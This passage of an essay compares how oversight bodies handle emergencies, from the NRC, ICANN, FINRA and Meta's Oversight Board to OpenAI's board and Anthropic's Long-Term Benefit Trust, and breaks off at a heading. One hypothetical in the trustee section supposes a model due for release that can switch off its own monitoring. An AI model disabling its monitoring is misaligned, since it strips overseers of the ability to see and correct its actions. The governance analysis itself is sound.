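Selection can also make a body look more prone to deadlock than it is. The EU's appeal committee confirmed a "no opinion" result in 36 of the 40 cases it received between 2011 and 2015, but it received only cases on which governments had already failed to agree. Across all EU committees in 2015, about 2% of 1,726 opinions were "no opinion". A founder can't use either figure to predict how often a new AI board would deadlock, because that depends on how many of its cases would be as divisive as GM crops.

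A fairer measure would start when somebody first had evidence of a problem and stop when the body acted or the chance to act had passed. For Iran, it would start in August 2002 rather than at the first vote.

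## Case histories: a nuclear commission, ICANN, FINRA and Meta's Oversight Board

Case histories can show some of what voting records omit. Four bodies have records detailed enough to trace each one from its design through a crisis to a repair: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC); ICANN, which runs the internet's naming system; FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers; and Meta's Oversight Board.

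### Five commissioners and one reactor

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 with five members, at most three from the same party, and gave each an equal say in its decisions, but nobody had settled how the five would run an emergency.

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The worst confusion came two days later, on Friday morning. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's emergency center in Maryland calculated that a certain kind of leak would expose people near the plant to 1,200 millirem of radiation an hour, enough to justify an evacuation. Moments later they heard that a helicopter had measured exactly 1,200, and they took this as confirmation. But the helicopter had taken its reading just above the plant's vent stack, where radiation was far higher than on the ground. At about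 9:15, a commission official phoned the state's emergency agency and recommended evacuating everyone within ten miles.

He had not asked the commissioners, who were several miles away in Washington. Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, phoned the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who told him that an evacuation was unnecessary. Hendrie had very little information. He told his fellow commissioners that he and the governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". Thornburgh spoke to Hendrie again and, soon after noon, advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. Well over 100,000 people left the area.

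Over the weekend, NRC staff in Washington feared that a bubble of hydrogen inside the reactor might explode, and some commissioners leaned toward recommending an evacuation within two miles. Engineers at the plant thought an explosion was impossible. They were right, because the reactor contained too little free oxygen.

The commission lacked reliable information and had not decided who spoke for it, and these were bigger problems than slowness. Within about an hour on Friday morning, two parts of the agency gave Pennsylvania opposite advice. The fastest recommendation, to evacuate, was the mistaken one, and a single administrator who misread the same figure might have ordered the same evacuation.

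### A stronger chairman

President Carter appointed a 12-member commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 the commission reported that it could not tell what the five NRC commissioners were supposed to do, and that they did not seem sure themselves. It recommended replacing them with a single administrator whom the U.S. president could dismiss.

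Carter chose to keep all five commissioners but give the chairman more power. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), had found the NRC complacent in its first five years, partly because the commissioners had never clearly defined their own role. But GAO's *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980* concluded that a commission was better than a single head for deciding policy, and that a stronger chairman would make daily operations more efficient.

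The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980) leaves policy, rulemaking and the judging of cases to the full commission. If members disagree about whether something belongs in one of these categories, a majority decides. In an emergency at a particular plant, the chairman alone can declare the emergency, issue orders, set specific policies and advise the public.

The plan requires the chairman, when using this power, to follow the commission's general policies, keep the other members informed as far as the emergency allows, and give them a complete report afterward. Under Carter's original proposal, described in the White House's *Message of the President*, the commission would also approve plans for various emergencies in advance. Any employee who thinks the agency is neglecting a critical safety problem can go directly to any commissioner.

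Most of the commissioners disliked the plan. In *Statement of John F. Ahearne*, Ahearne, who had replaced Hendrie as chairman, had to present Congress with their objections, which he did not share because he would have preferred a single administrator. The commissioners accepted that the chairman should handle emergencies but objected to his everyday control over staff and information. They argued that a chairman would need so much power only if he lacked the support of most members, and that he could then use it to frustrate them. He could decide what the other four learned about the agency, and they could not hold him accountable for many of his actions.

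The president can appoint and remove the chairman, so the commissioners also expected the White House to gain influence that outsiders could not see. They said the plan had "the worst features of the single administrator and collegial agency proposals". They asked for the right to take up any agency business by majority vote, which would have let the chairman act freely until three members objected.

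They got part of what they wanted. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Message to the Congress Transmitting Amendments* (Carter, 1980) added four senior posts to those that needed the commission's approval, and made explicit that the chairman must keep the members "fully and currently informed". The final plan did not include the general right to overrule him. The plan took effect by October 1980, about 18 months after the accident.

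### The emergency powers in use

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Gregory Jaczko, chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), used his emergency powers to direct the agency's response. In a written defense that the NRC published, he argued that the agency's operations center was meant to have "a single responsible official in charge", and that no procedures existed for the full commission to run it.

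The 1980 plan covers emergencies at facilities that the NRC licenses or regulates, and the NRC regulates none in Japan. The agency's regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, likewise refers to an emergency "involving an NRC Licensee". Accounts of the Inspector General's verdict on this point differ. World Nuclear News' *Jaczko probe concludes* reported that Jaczko had not exceeded his authority, since the NRC had also used the emergency powers during the attacks of September 11, 2001. Atomic Insights' *Why was Jaczko asked to resign?*, a post on a nuclear advocate's blog, emphasized a finding that he had departed from the plan's explicit wording and relied on his general counsel's debatable interpretation. Both accounts could be accurate, because an investigator can think that a law's wording does not cover an action and still excuse an official who had a precedent and a lawyer's advice.

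Jaczko's colleagues did not know whether he was using his emergency powers or his ordinary ones, and no rule required him to tell them. The Inspector General found that he had kept them adequately informed about events. Markey's office (2011) said he had kept them "fully informed", but Jaczko had once worked for Markey, a Democratic congressman.

The commissioners' 1980 predictions proved largely accurate. According to World Nuclear News, the Inspector General found that Jaczko had tried to control what staff told the other commissioners, and had once ordered a senior official to change a staff recommendation. Witnesses also described him bullying staff into taking his side. All four of his colleagues complained about him but could not remove him as chairman. He announced his resignation in 2012.

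Congress has since closed one of the gaps. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification and reports by Chairman*, a chairman who starts using emergency powers must notify the other commissioners and four congressional committees within a day and explain why the circumstances justify using them. The chairman must also report to the committees at least once a week.

The emergency powers made the NRC quicker but did not improve the chairman's information. Five days after the earthquake, the NRC advised Americans within 50 miles of the Japanese plant to leave, and Jaczko told Congress that a pool of used fuel there had lost all its water, when in fact it still had some. As in 1979, officials far from the plant had drawn a wrong conclusion from poor data. No American reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since, so the emergency powers have never been tested in the situation Carter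 designed them for.

### ICANN and its stakeholders

ICANN began in 1998 as a private nonprofit corporation in California. It decides, for example, which new endings internet addresses can have and which companies may sell them. A nominating committee picks eight of the board's 16 voting directors. The groups for general domains such as .com, national domains such as .uk, and the numerical addresses behind them each pick two. One director represents ordinary internet users, and the chief executive has the last seat. Governments advise the board through a committee but have no vote.

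Until 2016, ICANN also worked under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which could in principle have given the work to someone else. People with narrower complaints could use the independent review process, in which outside arbitrators judge whether the board has followed ICANN's rules.

The first full test of this process concerned .xxx, a domain for pornography. The board moved toward approving it in 2005, then rejected it in 2007 after several governments objected. The applicant asked for a review, and in 2010 the arbitrators decided by two votes to one that the board had broken its rules. They also decided that their ruling was only advisory, but the board chose to follow it and approved .xxx in 2011.

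When the United States gave up its contract with ICANN in 2016, ICANN's participants needed another way to restrain the board. They created the Empowered Community, made up of five groups: the three that pick two directors each, the internet users' committee and the governments' committee. California law lets the Empowered Community go to court to enforce its power to appoint and remove directors.

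| What the Empowered Community can do | Groups that must support it | Objections that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one director picked by the nominating committee | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| Approve a change to the fundamental bylaws | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| Reject the annual budget | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| Remove the whole board | 4 of 5 | 2 |

A group that picked a director can also remove that director itself, by a three-quarters vote.

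The limit on objections makes the first two rows stricter than they look. If three groups want to remove a director and two object, the director stays. If one of the two abstains instead, the director goes. Removing the whole board, however, needs four supporters, so two groups can block it by doing nothing. Petitions, discussion and voting can take about ten weeks in total, which may be reasonable for dismissing a board but is much too slow for stopping an urgent decision.

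The 2016 reforms also made independent reviews binding, but a dispute over the .web domain showed that this could achieve little when the complaint was that the board had not decided. Nu Dotco won the right to run .web at auction in July 2016 for $135 million. Verisign, which runs .com, provided the money, and Afilias, a losing bidder, argued that this secret arrangement broke the auction's rules. ICANN's directors discussed the matter that November and chose to put off a decision while formal disputes were pending.

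In 2021, arbitrators found that ICANN had violated its bylaws by failing to decide whether the arrangement was allowed, and they sent the question back to the board. In 2023 the board found that Nu Dotco had not broken the rules, and the losing side began another review. The arbitrators had good reason not to decide the question themselves, since their job was to judge ICANN's conduct. But the board's answer came nearly seven years after the auction.

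### The .org sale

ICANN handled its best-known recent case much faster. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, announced that it would sell the organization that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private investment firm, for $1.135 billion. The many charities that use .org addresses feared that the new owner would raise prices, which ICANN had stopped capping a few months earlier, or give in to governments that wanted critics offline.

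The sale needed ICANN's consent, but under ICANN's contract with the registry, silence counted as consent once a deadline had passed. ICANN asked for more information, and the two sides repeatedly agreed to extend the deadline. On April 30, 2020, the board refused consent, citing the $360 million of debt the deal would put on the registry and the loss of a nonprofit owner with a public mission.

ICANN's multi-party board rejected a billion-dollar deal in under six months, but its accountability mechanisms may not deserve the credit. The Empowered Community did not use any of its powers. Two weeks before the decision, California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, urged ICANN to reject the sale and warned that his office might act. The directors may have been persuaded by the evidence, the public campaign or the prospect of a fight with the state, and their published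 reasons do not show how much each mattered.

Supporters of the sale thought ICANN had gone beyond its technical role and acted like a regulator. This objection is serious because a board that stretches its powers to stop a bad deal can stretch them again for worse reasons. But if ICANN had kept strictly to technical questions, it could have done little to address the charities' main worry.

The deadline extensions mattered as much as the final vote. The Internet Society still owned the registry while ICANN deliberated, so the several extra months did the charities no harm. If the registry had refused to extend the deadline, the directors would have had to decide with less information or let the deal be approved by default.

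### FINRA and the frauds it missed

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organization, a private body that is funded by an industry and makes and enforces rules for it, usually under a government agency. Most American firms that sell securities to the public have to join. FINRA inspects them and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals from firms FINRA has punished. A firm that loses its appeal can go to court.

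Member firms elect some of FINRA's governors, with separate seats for small, mid-sized and large firms. Public governors must outnumber industry ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that this rule is meant to offset the conflict of interest created by industry funding. The article compares that conflict to the one at credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

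Two frauds tested the design. FINRA had existed for about a year and a half when Bernard Madoff confessed in December 2008 to running the largest Ponzi scheme in history. Two months later, the SEC accused Allen Stanford of a fraud involving billions of dollars in certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. Both men controlled brokerage firms that FINRA and its predecessor had regularly inspected. Madoff had also chaired Nasdaq when that predecessor owned it.

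FINRA's board set up a special committee to find out what had gone wrong in the Stanford and Madoff cases, and published its report in 2009. The committee found that at least five sources had warned about Stanford's certificates between 2003 and 2005. Staff doubted that certificates from a foreign bank counted as securities under FINRA's jurisdiction, and they did not pass the warnings up urgently enough. Madoff ran his fraud through an advisory business outside FINRA's authority, but the committee thought examiners had missed signs that deserved a closer look.

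A majority of public governors could not help much with either failure, because the problems started with staff well below the board. Even with more independent governors, the board would still have depended on others to tell it about Stanford.

The SEC, which supervises FINRA, did no better. Its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992, and that its examiners in Texas had suspected Stanford of running a Ponzi scheme since 1997. So FINRA's failure was partly a failure of government too. In Stanford's case, both regulators had warnings years before the collapse, and investors kept buying. That is a reason to doubt that a private regulator and its public supervisor will catch each other's mistakes.

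FINRA responded by creating an office to detect fraud and improving how staff handled tips. It could make these changes itself fairly quickly, but it needed Congress to close the gap in its jurisdiction that Madoff had exploited. The committee wanted Congress to consider giving FINRA authority over investment advisers, which would have covered Madoff's fraudulent business, but Congress has not granted it.

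### Whether public governors stay public

The Council on Foreign Relations article also describes a worry about "composition drift". Governors who count as public members can acquire new conflicts of interest, and the board's attention can shift from the public's priorities without any change in the official balance.

Suppose a board has 11 public governors and ten from the industry. Two of the public governors later become paid advisers to an investment fund whose profits depend on the firms the board regulates. The public side still formally has a majority of 11 to ten, but it may now lose by 12 to nine on a rule that would cost those firms money. The founders could have prevented this by checking governors' outside interests every year, not only at appointment.

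The worry is plausible, but drift does not explain why FINRA missed Stanford and Madoff. Comparing public governors' votes before and after they took on new financial ties would make the worry easier to assess, but FINRA would have to publish those votes.

### Expelling a firm before anyone reviews the decision

FINRA's dispute with Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, was about speed. In 2022 a FINRA hearing panel ordered Alpine expelled for misusing customers' money and told it to stop certain practices while it appealed. FINRA later accused the firm of violating the order to stop those practices thousands of times and tried to expel it through an expedited process. Alpine went to court, arguing that a private organization could not use this much government power without government control.

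In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled, by two votes to one, that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to seek review had run out. An expulsion would take effect at once and probably destroy the firm, so a later victory at the SEC might be worthless. The court let the expedited proceeding continue, though the third judge would have stopped that too.

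The ruling was preliminary and concerned one kind of penalty, so FINRA can still inspect firms and fine them. But it exposes a problem for any private body with stop authority, including the proposed FINRA-style AI regulators. A court may find that the body has too much power if its penalty takes effect before a public agency can review it, but delaying the penalty lets the firm carry on in the meantime. A temporary halt to an AI model might be easier to defend than an expulsion because the company could survive it and resume selling the model if it won its challenge.

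### Meta's board and the single post

Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about particular posts. Meta must restore or remove the post within a week unless doing so would break the law. The board's policy recommendations are only advisory, but Meta has to respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days.

The board normally has 90 days to decide a case. It can expedite urgent ones, at first within 30 days and, since 2023, in as little as 48 hours. Users had submitted more than a million appeals by the end of 2021, but the board published only 20 decisions that year. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that it had issued more than 200 by July 2026. That is about three a month since the first decisions came out in January 2021.

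The Oversight Board can have a wide effect even with a small caseload, because a ruling on one post can guide Meta on thousands of similar ones. But Meta decides how far to apply each ruling to other posts, so the wider effect depends partly on the company's goodwill.

### The Trump decision

The board's hardest early case began after a crowd attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Facebook suspended President Trump's accounts, first for 24 hours and then indefinitely. On January 21, Facebook asked the board whether the suspension was right and how it should treat political leaders in general.

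On May 5, the board agreed that Facebook was right to suspend Trump, but objected that the company's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension. It gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that fitted its rules and the seriousness of the violation. The board wrote that Facebook "seeks to avoid its responsibilities" by imposing a vague penalty and then referring the case to the board.

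The criticism was fair, but the board also avoided the hardest question. Facebook wanted somebody else to settle how long a president should stay off its platform, and the board left that decision to Facebook. The board's choice has a respectable defense, much like that of ICANN's arbitrators. A reviewing body that invents a penalty becomes responsible for the policy it is supposed to judge. If the board had chosen the penalty, Facebook could also have blamed it for whatever followed, as the deciders in the Zurich delegation game shifted blame to their deputies.

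In June 2021, Facebook set Trump's suspension at two years from its starting date, and restored his accounts in early 2023. The company did end up with the responsibility, so the board's refusal worked in that respect. In January 2025, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension.

The board had taken 104 days to rule, two weeks more than its normal limit, after receiving more than 9,000 public comments. The delay did little damage to platform safety because Trump remained suspended throughout. If Facebook had left his accounts active until the board ruled, they would have stayed active for the rest of the crisis.

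Getting information was a bigger problem. The board asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven in full, including some about how its design choices might have amplified Trump's posts. Facebook also told the board that it used a special review system for prominent users in only a small number of decisions. That September, the Wall Street Journal revealed that the system covered millions of users. The board said publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, but could not force the company to hand over documents.

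### When the company changed the rules

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. These changes affected far more posts than all of the Oversight Board's decisions combined, and the board had no vote on them. It could review individual posts under the new rules and recommend changes. It did both in April, when it criticized Meta for acting hastily and not publishing any prior assessment of the effects on human rights.

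Meta had not broken its agreement with the board. The founding documents gave the board binding power over individual cases and left policy to the company. An AI company could follow the same pattern by letting a board rule on complaints about individual chatbot answers while keeping sole control over which models to train and release. Even if the company followed every ruling, the board might never influence the decisions that carried the most risk.

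### What the board's members recommend for AI

In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, drew on its experience to advise AI companies. They want independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. Their minimum requirements include funding the company cannot take back, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, members from around the world and a duty to act. They also want the company to respond publicly to binding decisions and to advice.

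They want such bodies to use outside standards that a company cannot change when they become inconvenient. Their own board relies on international human rights law. They cite a related criticism from another board member, Suzanne Nossel, that the "constitution" Anthropic wrote to guide its AI model Claude has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognize the rights of Claude's users. An outside standard would not help with the missing evidence in the Trump case or the policy changes of 2025, but it would give outsiders something stable to judge a company against.

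All three have a stake in the board's reputation. Meta also funds the board and competes with Anthropic in AI. None of this makes their advice wrong, and Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that the board is "far from perfect". Their main evidence of influence is that Meta has adopted about 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations "either whole or in part". That figure calls for some caution because it is the board's own count and gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a major policy change. A partly adopted recommendation may also have lost its most important part.

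Their minimum requirements are strong on independence and weaker on speed. They argue that society needs institutions that can respond faster than legislators, but they do not require a deadline or a rule about what happens while the board deliberates. They also want the overseers to control their own membership. A board that chooses its own members and whose funding nobody can withdraw would be hard for a company to capture, but also hard for anyone else to correct. Publishing its reasons would mean explaining its decisions, but would not make the board accountable for them.

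### Four cases chosen with hindsight

The delays in these cases are not directly comparable, because phoning a governor and reviewing a corporate sale are different kinds of work. But it helps to look at what was happening while each body was deciding.

| Case | From | To | Delay | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | NRC staff recommend evacuation | Governor advises some residents to leave | About three hours | Most residents stay |
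| .org | Owner announces the sale | ICANN refuses consent | Five and a half months | Nonprofit keeps the registry |
| Stanford | First warnings reach FINRA's predecessor in 2003 | SEC sues in 2009 | More than five years | Stanford keeps selling |
| Trump's accounts | Facebook refers the case | Oversight Board rules | 104 days | Accounts stay suspended |

ICANN and the Oversight Board could safely take months to decide because the risky action could not happen while they waited. FINRA's delay was disastrous for investors because Stanford could keep selling until someone stopped him. This fits the theory that the default outcome can matter more than the number of votes a decision needs, though four cases are far too few to measure how much more.

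The cases are also a biased sample. They have detailed records because something went wrong, or nearly did, and investigators, courts or reporters took an interest. A commission that handled a small emergency well, or missed a danger nobody ever discovered, probably did not get a 12-member inquiry. So these four cases cannot show how often multi-party bodies fail, or whether they fail more often than single officials do.

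These cases are better at disproving sweeping claims. ICANN's refusal of the .org sale shows that a board full of competing interests can stop a powerful company. FINRA's record shows that a government supervisor does not reliably catch what a private regulator misses. Jaczko's chairmanship makes it hard to argue that naming one responsible official is enough to ensure accountability.

It is harder to tell which repairs worked. The NRC's reorganization after 1979 changed its emergency powers, appointments and flow of information all at once, so the effects of each change can't be separated. The industries also differ. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and can expel one without much effect on the market, but only a few companies build frontier AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, no FINRA examination has produced a national security secret. An AI overseer would soon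 find such secrets and could not publish them.

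## The record so far of bodies overseeing AI developers

Bodies that oversee AI developers have existed for only a few years, and many of them work in private. Some of the earliest are inside the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave people with no financial stake in the business some power over it. The European Union, the United Nations and several governments have since set up public bodies. Overseers have twice openly overruled the management of a leading developer, once from inside the company and once from the US government. Both decisions were made quickly and lasted less than three weeks.

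### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. Investors had put in billions of dollars, but the nonprofit's six directors chose the chief executive, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. On November 17, four of the six dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave no examples. Microsoft, the largest investor, found out minutes before the public did.

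Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Altman. The board gave way, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Four votes were the smallest possible majority, so each of the four was needed. One of the four directors, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said on the Monday that he regretted his part and signed the employees' letter. OpenAI's founders had planned for one veto player, and the directors formally needed nobody else's agreement. But there turned out to be at least three veto players, because OpenAI could not run without its staff or Microsoft's money and computers, which gave both the staff and Microsoft something close to a veto.

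The board's silence weakened its position. Helen Toner, one of the four, didn't give a detailed public account until the following May. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. If the board had explained this on the first day, some employees might have taken its side. But many employees were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company staying intact, so even a good explanation might not have been enough.

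People still disagree about why the board acted. Gioino mentions reports that safety concerns were part of the reason. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm that reviewed the episode for the company concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, the directors most concerned about safety left, and leading safety researchers followed. In a paper with Idan Reiter, Fried compares OpenAI to Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell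 by more than $20 billion, though the dispute may not account for the whole decline. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there.

In both cases, the people the directors had overruled could not easily remove the directors but found a way to bypass them. Two examples can't show that this always happens. No one knows how OpenAI would have treated safety if the directors had done nothing, and some of the researchers might have left anyway.

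### The test that went ahead without approval

OpenAI and Microsoft also shared a narrower body, the Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve either company's release of their most capable models. In 2022, Microsoft began testing a new version of Bing on users in India. In June 2024, the New York Times, citing former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, reported that the test had gone ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4. It then confirmed that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

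This board had the stricter of the two possible defaults, since a company was supposed to wait for its approval. But Microsoft ran the search engine and could start the test by itself. An approval requirement is only as strong as whatever stops a company from going ahead without approval, such as a technical lock, a penalty or a person who would notice. By approving the test afterward, the board also made it harder to say that anyone had done wrong.

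OpenAI's directors were slow to hear about the breach. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about it, though nobody had mentioned it in the meeting. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they learned about a safety problem through a chance conversation. FINRA's governors were in much the same position when warnings about Allen Stanford reached only the staff.

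### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI now has a Safety and Security Committee with stronger powers. In October 2025, the company finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors and has its own committee, the Safety and Security Committee, which can veto decisions on safety grounds. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can halt a model's release or require the company to add safeguards.

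This is real stop authority, and the committee, which had four members in late 2025, is presumably small enough to meet at short notice. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Nearly every other Foundation director sits on both. Fried told Gioino that the present directors are unlikely to "do anything crazy", but that they are no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were, and that their successors might be less agreeable. He worries about a rash intervention, but the overlap between the boards could equally prevent a necessary one, because directors who had just approved a launch plan would have to support halting it.

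Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a committee that has found nothing worth stopping from one that is reluctant to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". They would accept an honest statement that a body has not yet stopped anything, and they care more about how many decisions changed after a challenge. OpenAI has good reasons to keep the details of a halt secret, since they might reveal a dangerous capability or an upcoming product. Publishing only the number of halts and the number of decisions changed after a challenge would reveal neither.

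### Anthropic's case for a trust

Anthropic tried a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When it introduced the Trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that ordinary company law gives directors an incentive to favor profit because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public can't, even though a dangerous AI system could harm people who have never dealt with its developer. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors were allowed to consider those people, but nobody could make them do so.

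The Trust is supposed to fill this gap. It has five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and it holds a special Class T share that has no investment value but carries the power to choose directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust would at first choose one of five directors, then two, then three.

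Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to describe its structure to investors in a prospectus. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust can elect and remove the directors who hold a majority of the authorized seats. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the five kinds of shares in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

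| Share | Who holds it | What the holder can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | The Trust | Who fills a majority of the board's seats |
| Class F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else, including the remaining directors |
| Class A | Public investors and the co-founders | At most 49.9% of that vote |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
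| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Unless a majority of the founders agree on how to vote the founders' share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other stockholders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company.

### What the trustees can and cannot do

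The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). It can only replace directors, who could then dismiss him. The prospectus also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

Suppose a trustee learns on the 6th of the month that a model due for release on the 10th can switch off its own monitoring. The trustees cannot order the company to wait, but they can try to persuade the directors. If that fails, they can remove the directors they chose and find replacements, who might then halt the release, but all of this would have to happen within four days. Some decisions also need a supermajority of the board, according to Gioino. If the Trust had chosen four of seven directors, a decision that required two-thirds would need five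 votes, so the Trust's directors could not pass it alone.

Anthropic expected the trustees to make sure, over years, that the company's leaders had reasons to test models carefully rather than rush to be first. It expected them to leave daily decisions alone, and it did not design the Trust for emergencies of this sort. Choosing directors is a sensible way to exert that long-term influence, but someone else then has to be able to stop a release quickly. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

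The trustees have better access to information than many overseers in earlier cases. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees receive advance notice of certain major actions and can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some circumstances, for example to protect customers' confidential data or avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. But the trustees have to know what to ask for. Meta's Oversight Board asked Facebook dozens of questions in the Trump case and still did not learn the scale of the company's special review system.

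### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change it. The trustees can agree on a change with the stockholders. They can also agree on one with the directors, but only until the Trust can elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grows over time.

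Critics have focused on the third. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked AI companies' safety practices, complained in 2024 or earlier that Anthropic had not published the required percentages. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether two or three big investors were enough to abolish the Trust. The site added that investors might never need to use the power, because trustees who knew about it would avoid anything investors disliked.

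Fried agrees with this prediction but approves of the outcome. He calls the provision a kill switch and thinks it makes the Trust workable, since trustees who fear removal will push the company in a certain direction but not too far. OpenAI's directors had no such limit in 2023 and overreached, in his view. The two sides differ mainly over whether it is worse for trustees to be too weak or to overreach. A critic who expects the trustees to face a real catastrophe one day wants them to be able to defy investors. Fried thinks that guardians with that power will eventually use it badly, and lose both the fight and their influence.

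The prospectus may have changed who can overrule the Trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can do so. If, hypothetically, changing the Trust took 75% of the general vote, the founders' special share would supply 50.1 percentage points, and they would need about half of the remaining votes. Everyone else combined would have only 49.9%, too little to change the Trust without the founders. Amazon and Google, which AI Lab Watch had named as a concern, hold mainly shares without a general vote. If Mowshowitz is right, trustees now have less to fear from outside investors and more to fear from the people they are supposed to check. That might be an improvement if the founders care more about safety than investors do, but the Trust was supposed to make safety depend less on who is in charge.

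Trustees answer to few people besides one another, so their fellow trustees are their main forum in Bovens's terms. They serve one-year terms, and the trustees in office choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Anthropic can go to court to enforce the Trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Members of the public can't sue to enforce them, although the Trust exists largely for the public's benefit.

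### Five seats and four trustees

The Trust's membership has rarely been stable. In October 2026, its chairman, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the only one of the first five trustees still serving. The other trustees at that point were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined that month. The fifth seat was empty.

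With one of its five seats vacant, the Trust can split two to two. If it requires a majority of all five seats, a proposal needs votes from three of the four remaining trustees instead of three of five. The board has a similar weakness, because the Trust's majority there is counted by authorized seats, not sitting directors. If the Trust chose four of the seven directors and one of those four resigned, the board would have three directors chosen by the Trust and three others until the Trust filled the seat. Jay Kreps, whom the Trust chose for the board in 2024, left in May 2026.

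Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The first group of trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend. None of the four trustees serving in October 2026 had made a career in that field. This would be a serious problem if they had to decide in four days whether a test result justified replacing the board, but it is less of a problem if their job is to pick capable directors, which takes judgment about people.

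The Trust, which is meant to be a check on management, also allowed Anthropic to weaken another one. Because the Trust controls most of the board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard reported that Anthropic was using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

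When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The Trust has appointed directors, including Narasimhan in April 2026, but in June Fried thought it was still untested and would need to work for ten or 15 years before other companies copied it.

### The training delay of November 2026

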